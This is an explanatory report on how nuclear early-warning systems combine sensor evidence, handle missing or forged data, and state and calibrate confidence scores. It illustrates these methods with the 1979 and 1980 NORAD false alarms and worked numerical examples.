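Suppose one sensor locates an object to within one kilometer from north to south and three kilometers from east to west, and another sensor does the reverse. If their errors were independent, the combined error would be 0.95 kilometers in each direction. Covariance intersection, which does not assume independence, gives 1.3 kilometers. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes this as achieving consistency by being conservative. The stated error may be larger than necessary, but it will not be too small as long as the original sensor reports did not understate their own errors.

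This much caution would be a problem in a nuclear alert. In the invented example, the same weighted average gives a probability of about 1 percent after both the satellite and the radar have reported, because the method allows for the possibility that the radar adds no new information. Using it would prevent false certainty but also lose the benefit of a second sensor. Engineers do better if they can find out which parts of the system the sensors share and apply the cautious method only to those.

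A rule to count each source only once has a similar drawback. Shao and colleagues analyzed cases in which one source issues three agreeing reports, each correct 65 percent of the time. Together, the reports are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and exactly one only at a correlation of 1. Counting the source once is therefore right when the reports are copies, but it discards evidence when they come from, say, three separate looks by one satellite.

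### When sources contradict each other

Bayes' rule requires a probability for every possibility, even where there is little evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer introduced in 1976 using a rule by Arthur Dempster, lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. A satellite program might assign 0.6 to "missile" and 0.4 to "missile or something harmless". This means that the probability of a missile lies somewhere between 60 and 100 percent, not that there is a 40 percent chance the object is harmless.

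Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each belief of one by each belief of the other. The product counts toward whatever the two beliefs have in common, or toward the total conflict, K, if they contradict each other. The rule then discards K and divides the remaining products by 1 − K so that they sum to one.

Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to this final division in 1979. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh’s Example*, set out his counterexample with numbers. One doctor gives a patient a 0.9 chance of meningitis and 0.1 of a brain tumor. Another gives 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumor. The products are:

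| | Doctor 2: concussion, 0.9 | Doctor 2: tumor, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor 1: meningitis, 0.9** | conflict, 0.81 | conflict, 0.09 |
| **Doctor 1: tumor, 0.1** | conflict, 0.09 | tumor, 0.01 |

The conflict adds up to 0.99. The remaining 0.01 is all for a tumor, and dividing it by 1 − 0.99 gives 1. The rule therefore treats a tumor as certain, although both doctors thought it unlikely. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) repeats the calculation with doctors who each give a tumor only 0.01, and the answer is still 1.

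The same could happen in a warning center. Suppose one program assigns 0.9 to a space launch and 0.1 to an attack, while another assigns 0.9 to a sensor fault and 0.1 to an attack. Dempster's rule would combine these into complete certainty of an attack.

Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. Each doctor gives the other's preferred diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, so a tumor is the only explanation that neither has ruled out. Multiplying the same probabilities under Bayes' rule, with equal priors, would also make a tumor certain. If each doctor instead gave the other's diagnosis a 1 percent chance and lowered their own to 89 percent, the probability of a tumor would drop from 100 percent to 36 percent. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, part of a statistics program's documentation, works through a reply along these lines by R. Haenni. With the changed model, the probability of a tumor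 is about 1 percent, and meningitis and concussion are each just under 50 percent.

Milan Daniel, a computer scientist in Prague, argues that the rule is valid only for independent and reliable sources. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but crews often can't verify either condition during an alert. Warning software would be safer if no single source could rule out a possibility.

Another reply is to keep the conflict in the result. The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets proposed doing this by leaving out the final division, as *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains. In the doctors' case, the output would be 0.99 conflict and 0.01 tumor. An officer who saw a similar result on a warning display would know that the sources disagreed almost completely and that the software had no basis for a confident answer.

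Some users of Dempster's rule keep the division but check the level of conflict first. A second example from Dezert and colleagues shows that this check can fail. In a missile-warning version with invented numbers, a satellite program assigns 0.7 to "attack" and 0.3 to "attack or space launch". A radar program assigns 0.8 to "no missile" and 0.1 to "attack or space launch", and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule returns exactly the satellite program's figures, as if the radar had reported nothing. It would do the same if the radar program had assigned only 0.05 to "no missile". The conflict would then be just 0.05, too low for the check to detect a problem.

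The cause is again that one source has completely ruled out a possibility, because the satellite program gives no weight to "no missile". One remedy is discounting, which moves part of a source's belief to "don't know" to allow for the chance that the source is unreliable. Discounting the satellite program by only 5 percent would raise "no missile" from zero to 17 percent. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that discounting can help but argues that it doesn't solve the underlying problem when conflict remains high. The result can also depend heavily on the size of the discount, which someone has to choose.

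*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002), written for Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, surveys a number of the many other rules researchers have proposed. Simple averaging gives the doctors' patient a 45 percent chance each of meningitis and concussion and a 10 percent chance of a tumor. Dezert and colleagues support this answer with a simulated circuit in which the currents through three lights represent the three diagnoses. When both halves of the circuit were switched on, the currents were in the same proportions as the averages. This is weak evidence, because currents in such a circuit add up, so their proportions had to match those of an average. Averaging also has a serious drawback for warning systems. If two independent sensors each give a 90 percent chance of a missile, their average is still 90 percent, although their agreement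 should increase confidence.

### What neural networks change

All of these methods need people to specify how the sensors' errors are related or to assume the worst case. A neural network, a machine-learning model trained by adjusting many numerical parameters, can learn the relationship from data. Shao and colleagues cite IFNet, which learns how much weight to give each sensor when the correlation between their errors is unknown. With enough examples of a radar falsely confirming a false satellite alarm, a network could learn to treat agreement between the two as weaker evidence, even if nobody had identified the cause.

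Getting enough examples is difficult. To show with 95 percent confidence that the radar falsely confirms fewer than one in ten false satellite alarms, engineers would need about 30 such alarms that the radar could have confirmed but didn't. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. Crews have plenty of data on minor false tracks but very little on serious alarms, when the sensors may share errors that they don't share in everyday operation. Engineers can simulate more cases, but then the network learns whatever dependence between the sensors they built into the simulation.

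Networks can also combine data at different stages of processing. In early fusion, the software merges nearly raw readings. In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own result, and the results are then combined. Many self-driving cars now use an approach between the two, in which networks turn each sensor's readings into numerical features and then merge them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes this as a good compromise between accuracy and limiting the amount of data to transmit.

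For nuclear warning, merging features could undermine dual phenomenology. If one network combines satellite and radar data into a single score, the crew no longer has two separate confirmations to compare. They couldn't tell whether both sensors supported the warning or a strong infrared signal had outweighed a radar that detected nothing. A warning system could avoid this by keeping an independent assessment for each sensor alongside the merged one. The textbook suggests a similar approach for cars, where an emergency braking system might read the radar directly.

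A network's weighting is also hard to inspect. In the Bayesian example, an officer can ask about the prior probability and the ratios of 990 and 950, and see how the estimate changes if one of them is wrong. A network may spread the radar's influence over millions of weights, and that influence may change with the satellite data. Engineers can remove one input and see how the score changes, but they learn only how the network behaves in that case. In the related field of robot mapping, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists interpretability, robustness and performance in new conditions as open research questions for systems that use learning from start to finish.

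The textbook favors a hybrid. A network interprets the raw data and produces measurements, each with an estimate of its error, and a conventional filter then combines them. Engineers can compare the estimated errors with the real ones on data the network hasn't seen, and correct the estimates before the filter uses them. They can also inspect how the filter combines the measurements, but not how the network interprets the data.

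The problem of shared sources also arises when language models combine written reports. Shao and colleagues tested four commercial models on nearly 3,000 artificial cases with a known correct answer. Each case had six reports from two sources, and the prompt stated which reports shared a source and how strongly they depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three copies of one report nearly as much weight as three independent reports. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight, so its estimates stayed too close to the prior probability.

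Telling the models to count each source once helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were copies but made it less accurate when they were independent. The instruction also made the two best models less accurate in the independent cases, where they followed it exactly and had a typical error of about 21 percentage points. An instruction that corrects one model may therefore make another worse, so a military that replaced its model would have to test the instruction again. The models also had exact information about how strongly the reports depended on each other, which nobody could give them in a real alert.

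## Missing, faulty and forged data

Bayes' rule can combine only the reports that arrive, and during an alert some may not. A radar may be down for repairs, a storm may have cut a cable, or a computer may be sending out test data. An empty radar display may mean that the radar scanned the area and detected nothing, which is evidence against an attack. It may also mean that the radar sent no data, which could be a coincidence or a sign that an attack has already reached it.

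### Silence and outage

In the invented example, a satellite alarm raised the probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 percent. If the radar is working and has had time to detect any missiles, it might still report none. The probability of such a report is 0.05 if there is an attack and 0.999 if there isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. The report would therefore lower the probability of an attack to about 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000.

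If the radar sends no data, the probability of an attack depends on why. An outage that is equally likely with or without an attack has a likelihood ratio of one, so the probability stays at 1 percent. But an enemy might well disable radars at the start of an attack. If an outage has a probability of 0.3 during an attack and 0.01 otherwise, its likelihood ratio is 30, and the probability of an attack rises to about 23 percent. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a crisis, in which analysts start from a prior probability of 1 in 1,000.

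| Radar report after the satellite alarm | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack, quiet day | Probability of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles detected | 950 | 90% | 99.9% |
| No data; outages are likelier in an attack | 30 | 23% | 97% |
| No data; outages are unrelated to attacks | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| Radar working, nothing detected | 0.05 | 0.05% | 5% |

Engineers could take the figure of 0.01 from maintenance records, but the figure of 0.3 can only be a guess. The result is sensitive to both. If the radar failed on one occasion in 1,000, the same outage would raise the probability on a quiet day to 75 percent. An ordinary breakdown that coincided with a false satellite alarm would therefore be more misleading in a reliable radar than in one that often fails. The outage and the false alarm might also have the same cause, such as a fault in a shared computer. If one in ten false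 satellite alarms came with a radar outage, the likelihood ratio would be 3 instead of 30, and the probability would be about 3 percent.

A radar's silence is evidence against an attack only if the radar could have detected the missiles. On Blair's timeline, ground radars first detect them between minutes 10 and 15, so a radar that reports nothing at minute five adds no information. If the radar covers only 75 percent of the area the missiles might cross, its silence lowers the probability of an attack to about 0.3 percent, compared with 0.05 percent under full coverage.

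The order in which sensors should detect a missile can also help reveal a false alert. In June 1978, a radar system called PARCS set off a Threat Assessment Conference that lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found a computer error. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told his superior that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning. PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence, so several others should have detected a real attack first.

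### Why data go missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data by the reason for the gap. The simplest is "missing completely at random", where the reason is unrelated to anything the system measures. *On What Depends the Robustness of Multi-source Models to Missing Data* (Mena, Arenas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sentinel-1B, an Earth-observation satellite that stopped working at the end of 2021. A power cut at a warning center on an ordinary day would be similar. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, reported that NORAD's main computers urgently needed an uninterruptible power supply.

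The second kind is called "missing at random", a confusing name because the chance of a gap depends on something the system did observe. For example, clouds block optical satellite images, but weather data may record the clouds. In a warning network, a crowded link might drop radar reports whenever the satellites send a burst of data, so radar outages would be more common during satellite alarms. But the software has already used the satellite data as evidence, so once it allows for the size of the burst, the outage adds no further evidence.

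Data are "missing not at random" when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. For example, a radar may have sent no report of incoming warheads because one of them destroyed it. The outage is evidence of what the report would have contained. Standard statistical methods can handle data that are "missing completely at random" or "missing at random". When data are missing not at random, analysts have to assume how the gap relates to the missing value, and they can't use the data that did arrive to check whether they are right.

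### How software copes with a lost input

The simplest remedy is to fill the gap with a fixed number, such as zero or the average of past readings. A warning radar's typical reading is "no missiles", since almost all of its scans detect no attack. Filling the gap with that reading gives a 0.05 percent probability of attack, whatever caused the outage. That is 20 times too low if the outage is unrelated to an attack, and more than 400 times too low if it is a kind that an attack makes more likely. A more careful program might use the radar's typical reading after past satellite alarms, but the result would be the same because none of those alarms came from a nuclear attack.

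Software can avoid this mistake by treating "no data" as a separate category. But it must then learn what an outage implies, and none of the recorded outages happened during a nuclear attack. A network trained on those records would treat outages as harmless.

Developers of other systems that combine sensors can also remove inputs during training, so that the model learns to work with whatever is left, or train a separate model for each sensor. Mena and colleagues compared such methods for identifying crops from optical images, radar, and weather and terrain data. The scores below are out of 100 and reflect both how many of a model's answers are right and how many real cases it finds.

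| Model | All four sources | Optical images missing | Radar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the raw inputs and fills gaps with zeros | 71.3 | 46.1 | 17.4 |
| Processes each source first; trained on every combination of missing sources | 73.2 | 65.2 | 51.6 |
| Combines a separate prediction from each source | 63.6 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Trained on radar alone | – | – | 55.8 |

The first model did badly even though its training had included gaps filled with zeros. With only radar left, it scored less than a third as high as a model trained only on radar. The second model's score fell much less, but this advantage didn't carry over to another task. When Mena and colleagues used it to identify tree species, its score fell from 68.0 to 27.1 without aerial photographs. With optical satellite images alone, it scored 5.5, against 65.8 for a model trained only on those images. The researchers recommend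 a specialized model wherever users expect to have just one source.

Tests on self-driving cars show even larger losses. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) measured how well three systems detected objects using cameras and a laser scanner, on a scale from zero to one. An ordinary fusion model fell from 0.669 to 0.011 when it lost the scanner, although all its cameras still worked. Two models built to tolerate missing inputs scored 0.20 and 0.35. *MambaFusion* (2026) removed inputs with a probability of 15 percent during training, and its model kept 85 percent of its normal score without cameras and 67 percent without the scanner. In *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025), one model that labels each part of a scene lost about 15 points without its color camera, although it still had up to three other sensors.

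Cars and crops are very different problems from missile warning, so the sizes of these losses probably won't carry over. But the results suggest that a military buyer should test a fusion system with each sensor missing in turn, and with only one left, because a good score with every sensor working is little evidence of how the system will perform in either case.

These methods aim to reduce the harm from missing data, but none of them treats the gap as evidence, a limitation that matters more for nuclear warning than for cars. When developers remove inputs at random, the model learns that gaps are unrelated to anything else. A separate satellite-only model would correctly give 1 percent after an unrelated outage, but it would also give 1 percent after an enemy had destroyed the radar. Engineers could account for that possibility by adding a likelihood ratio for the outage itself.

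A sensor that sends wrong data can do more harm than one that sends none. On a second scale, which also counts errors in position, size and speed, the car model that scored 0.011 without its scanner normally scored 0.70. It scored 0.54 with the scanner alone, but only 0.42 with both the scanner and cameras when Essl and colleagues severely misaligned them. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports drops of 5 to 16 percentage points in leading systems when a sensor fails or drifts out of alignment. It proposes a model that estimates how reliable each sensor is and gives less weight to doubtful ones. With failed sensors, this model lost 1.2 points, while a strong competitor lost about five.

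If software in a warning system discounts a sensor because its readings conflict with those of the others, it may discard the only accurate one. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, conflicting data from different sources exposed the errors.

### The false alarms of 1979

On October 3, 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported that a submarine had launched a missile that would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the radar reported this "with high confidence". The radar was working, but a spent rocket body in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth, had been misidentified as a missile.

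No real object triggered the November 9 alarm. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Brown had written for President Carter. A simulated attack meant for a test had entered NORAD's live warning system, which automatically sent it to the other command posts.

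In Brown's account, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than 60 seconds, because they also received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the warning satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no missiles, though the radars, the satellites and the satellites' links were all working normally. The Pentagon's command center had opened a Threat Assessment Conference, and the officers on it judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The figures may differ because the other command posts reached a conclusion before NORAD issued its formal one.

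By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, without the president aboard. Nuclear forces did not go on alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) also retells a more dramatic account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski. Its date is uncertain because its missile counts are closer to those displayed in June 1980 than in November 1979.

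NORAD had been testing software with a simulated attack, and the test data crossed into the live system. The U.S. Space Force says the test was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that staff couldn't reproduce the way the data had crossed over. Staff had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, and their superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test site for $16 million.

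The State Department expressed much more confidence to America's allies. Its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told NATO members that all commands had "unambiguously and correctly" identified the data as false. But Marshall Shulman, the department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence", and he worried about complacency.

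### The false alarms of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent a test message to the other command posts so that they could tell a dead line from an absence of warnings. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the numbers of missiles, so a single faulty component could turn it into a report of an attack. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), a 46-cent integrated circuit in a communications device at NORAD began replacing some of the zeros with twos, at random and differently for each command post.

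The fault first appeared on May 28, when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The only response was to start an investigation. The next false alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on June 3 and lasted much longer. This timeline combines the Senate report with Brown's memo to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
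|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles; 18 seconds later the number increases, and it soon reaches 200 |
| Less than 2 | The command orders bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer opens a Missile Display Conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed; the duty officer opens a Threat Assessment Conference |
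| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers didn't change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were receiving very different figures. The sensor check was the quickest. Brown explained that the direct sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. The sensor systems were all working properly, according to a fact sheet that Carter read on June 5 (since published by the National Security Archive), so the lack of detections was real evidence that the data were false.

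NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. When Strategic Air Command called to ask about the apparent attack, NORAD's officers said they had no sign of one. But they couldn't see the messages their equipment was sending to everyone else, so they couldn't explain why other screens showed missiles.

Officers took precautions even when they doubted the warnings. Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines even though it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of the conference routine, after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater considered the bomber alert prudent and concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who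 studied the alarms, was less reassured, arguing that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if relations had been worse.

Officers dismissed the alarm much faster than engineers found its cause. Days later, Brzezinski (1980), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Carter that nobody yet knew what had triggered the displays. NORAD installed a program to catch a repeat of the error and ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. On June 6 the error returned, and the new program failed to stop it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. Investigators later traced the fault to the integrated circuit,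 but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD couldn't make it fail again in tests.

NORAD then removed the spaces for missile numbers from the test message and gave its officers a screen showing what they were sending out. It also added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. A NORAD talking paper from July 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*, describes a similar rule, under which the bombers would wait for direct sensor data or a sufficient level of confidence from NORAD. The paper appears to set that level at medium or high, which would match the grades in Blair's timeline.

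These changes dealt with known faults but couldn't remove all the others. GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring and that computers at NORAD and the other commands still processed data differently.

### Ambiguous cyber and communications signals

A large rocket plume detected by an infrared satellite has few possible explanations, but cyber and communications data usually have many. An intruder in a warning network may be collecting information or preparing to disable the network, either in a conventional war or before a nuclear first strike. Each purpose requires much the same access, and the defender can observe the access but not the purpose. A lost connection to a radar site could result from a power cut, a damaged cable, jamming or an explosion.

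Spying is far more common than nuclear attack, so even a suspicious intrusion is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts discover an intrusion in 5 percent of weeks because of spying alone, and in 50 percent of weeks before a first strike. The likelihood ratio is ten, so a discovery would raise the probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000, and espionage would remain by far the more likely explanation.

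Conventional war makes these signals even harder to interpret. Because warning satellites and radars also support missile defense, an enemy might attack them to help its conventional missiles get through. If the probability of a radar outage without a nuclear attack rises from 0.01 in peacetime to 0.2 during such a war, the likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 1.5. In the crisis column of the earlier table, the outage would then raise the probability of a nuclear attack from 50 percent to only 60 percent, but an officer who used the peacetime figure would put it at 97 percent.

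Further evidence can narrow down the cause of a failure. Simultaneous failures at several distant sites are less likely to be accidental than a single failure, unless the sites share a network. But investigators may need weeks to work out who broke into a system and why, and a missile alert lasts minutes. For many cyber events, software could accurately offer no more in that time than a list of possible explanations with a probability for each.

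In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. A small crew in a deep bunker could launch the country's missiles if certain conditions were met. According to the National Security Archive, these included a loss of contact with political and military leaders and the detonation of nuclear weapons. Requiring detonations is an important safeguard, because communications can fail for many harmless reasons. Much about how the system worked remains secret.

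### Deliberate deception

Random faults seldom produce convincing signs of an attack. In June 1980, erroneous twos in the warning data gave the command posts contradictory numbers and indicated that some missiles had already landed, though nobody had noticed an explosion. A forger would try to avoid such contradictions. The simulated attack data of November 1979 is closer to what a forger would want to produce, because engineers had designed it to resemble a real attack. Officers still quickly recognised it as false because they had direct connections to working sensors that it hadn't reached.

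Dual phenomenology makes forgery harder, unless both sensors' data pass through one computer. Several sensors also give little protection if the software relies mainly on one. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the fusion models it tested relied heavily on their cameras, so tampering with the camera data badly damaged the combined result. It recommends that software assess each sensor's reliability and check whether the sensors agree.

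Digital signatures and provenance records can reveal whether somebody altered a report after it left the sensor, but they can't show that the sensor detected a real missile, since a sensor fed a false signal would still sign its report.

An enemy might also want to hide a real attack. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker could blind the radar while it still appeared to be working. In the invented example, the radar's silence would still lower the probability of an attack from 1 percent, but to about 0.24 percent instead of 0.05 percent.

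Crews may also stop believing the alarms. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause a real one to be ignored, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews of June 1980 could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy who made false satellite alarms ten times as common would cut the likelihood ratio of each alarm from 990 to 99, so a real alarm would raise the probability of an attack to only 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Crews would be right to take each alarm less seriously, which would help the attacker.

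## What a confidence score means and why it is hard to check

How far a crew should believe an alarm depends partly on what its confidence score measures. The Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for "confidence scoring" without defining it. A figure of 99 percent beside a missile alert could be the probability of an attack, the reliability of the sensor, the software's certainty about what kind of object it has detected, or the share of past alerts that were right. For the satellite alarm in the invented example, on a quiet day, these numbers are very different:

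| What the score may stand for | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of an attack, given the alarm | 1% |
| Reliability of the sensor (how often an attack would set off an alarm) | 99% |
| Certainty of the classification (how strongly the software favors "missile" over its other labels) | Could be 99.9% |
| Share of past alarms that came from a real attack | 0%, because there has never been one |

A satellite system described as "99 percent reliable" would raise an alarm for 99 percent of attacks. An officer can easily mistake that figure for the probability that an alarm comes from an attack, which is what the officer needs to know, and conclude that the alarm is almost certainly real.

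Officers can also mistake high confidence that an object is a missile for high confidence that an attack is under way. The Soviet missiles launched from the Kurile Islands in 1980 were real, so perfect software would have labelled them "missile" with a score near 100 percent, but there was no attack. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, there was no missile either. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the satellite system reported a missile strike with the "highest" confidence, although it had measured only a flash. They argue that a display reading "flash" would have been more transparent, though the officer would have had to interpret it.

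A track record can mislead when conditions change. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare two ways to report a forecast of civil unrest. Software could display a 90 percent chance of an uprising, or report that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second wording, which makes it easier to ask whether the present case resembles the past ones. In the invented example, a satellite alarm means a 1 percent probability of attack on a quiet day and 50 percent in a crisis, so a record compiled on quiet days would greatly understate the probability of attack in a crisis.

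### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of software that looks for disease in eye scans. If the software is well calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it rates as 80 percent likely to show disease do show it. Nobody can judge calibration from a single scan, because an eye with an 80 percent chance of disease may still be healthy.

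A common measure is the expected calibration error. Analysts sort predictions into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

error = sum over groups of (predictions in group ÷ all predictions) × |stated confidence − share correct|

Suppose a program classifies 100 tracks as missiles or something else:

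| Stated confidence | Tracks | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points |

The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5, or 8 percentage points. The program was overconfident about most tracks and slightly underconfident about the hardest ones, but the direction of the gap does not affect the measure.

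A low error doesn't make a score useful. The program was right about 77 tracks, so a program that gave the same answers but stated 77 percent every time would have an error of zero, yet its score wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Rare failures also barely change the error. If software classified a million tracks and was completely wrong about ten of them, those ten would add only 0.001 percentage points to the error, even if they were the only attacks.

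The result also depends on how analysts draw the groups. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies mainly on the Brier score, which needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true belief. The program in the table scores 0.174, slightly better than the 0.177 scored by the program that always states 77 percent, because its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

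### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar objects

Uncertainty can come from randomness in the data, which no amount of extra knowledge would remove, or from limits in what a model has learned, which more information could reduce. *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), calls the first kind aleatoric and the second epistemic. Probasco and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fair coin. Many flips will establish that the chance of heads is 50 percent, but they won't help anyone predict the next flip.

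In a missile alert, a score of 60 percent could mean that the satellite has a poor view of a familiar missile, or an excellent view of a type of object new to the software. The crew cannot tell which from the score alone. A few more scans may settle the question if the view is poor, but they may only repeat the same mistake if the object is unfamiliar, in which case the crew needs a different kind of evidence.

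Software may not even give an unfamiliar object a low score. A standard classifier calculates a raw score for each label it knows and converts these into percentages that add up to 100:

share for one label = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

Suppose the labels are "ballistic missile", "space launch" and "aircraft", and an ordinary plume produces raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives 67, 24 and 9 percent. In a very simple classifier, the raw scores might rise in proportion to brightness. An object ten times as bright, far brighter than anything in the training data, would then have raw scores of 20, 10 and 0, and the classifier would give "ballistic missile" a confidence score of 99.995 percent. Real networks are more complicated, but they can fail in the same way.

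Rudner and Toner describe software that reads handwritten zip codes and is given an image of a squashed bug. It has to divide 100 percent of its confidence among the ten digits, because it has no "none of the above" option. Adding that label wouldn't solve the problem, since developers can't collect examples of everything that isn't a digit. Rudner and Toner also point out that developers train classifiers mainly to give accurate answers, so there is no reason to expect a score of 99.9 percent to be right more often than one of 95 percent.

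The general problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the streets of San Francisco that then has to drive through snow in Boston. Engineers can prepare for such a shift only if they foresee it. For warning software, a shift might come from a new type of missile, an aging sensor, or a war with hundreds of launches in a day. Good calibration on the old data doesn't guarantee good calibration after any of these changes, and the software may give no sign that anything is wrong.

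### Why nobody can test the probability of attack

Every alarm in the history of nuclear early warning has been false. A program that always gave a zero probability of attack would have a perfect expected calibration error and Brier score on those alarms, both zero, but it would dismiss the first real attack. The historical record therefore can't distinguish this program from one that would recognise a real attack.

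Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent preemptive nuclear attack. They conclude that machine learning could at best detect unusual behavior. Even a correct detection might be hard to interpret, since a country preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears a first strike and is preparing to launch under attack.

Without real attacks to learn from, a program may reflect the beliefs of the people who supply its data. The KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of forces so that Soviet leaders would know when they needed to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted the leaders' belief that the United States wanted to be able to win with a first strike. The program's assessments then reinforced that belief. Nobody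 could correct its output by checking it against a record of actual attacks.

Developers and testers have to use flight tests, exercises and simulations instead. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) described a 2019 trial of the Space-Based Infrared System that combined real events with simulated threats. In a first review of the data, the system performed well but missed some of its targets. The Air Force couldn't imitate some emerging threats to the satellites, which limited what the trial could show.

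The problem has continued in missile defense, which uses the same satellites and early-warning radars. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, for fiscal year 2025, reports that adversaries are developing missiles faster than the Pentagon can develop targets and computer models to represent them. It calls for independent checks that the simulations adequately represent jamming, countermeasures and realistic numbers of missiles arriving together. These checks have sped up, but significant gaps remain. In spring 2025, the Space Force relied on modeling and simulation to test an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification at the early-warning radar in Clear, Alaska.

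Some parts of the task are much easier to test. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* describes satellites that record thousands of events a year besides missile launches, such as fires and explosions. It also describes a US intelligence center that catalogs the infrared signatures of missiles and aircraft. The satellites detected more than a dozen Iranian missiles in January 2020. According to DOT&E, the system detected and reported every real or simulated missile event in an earlier set of tests. Testers can also replay recordings of past events to compare new software with old.

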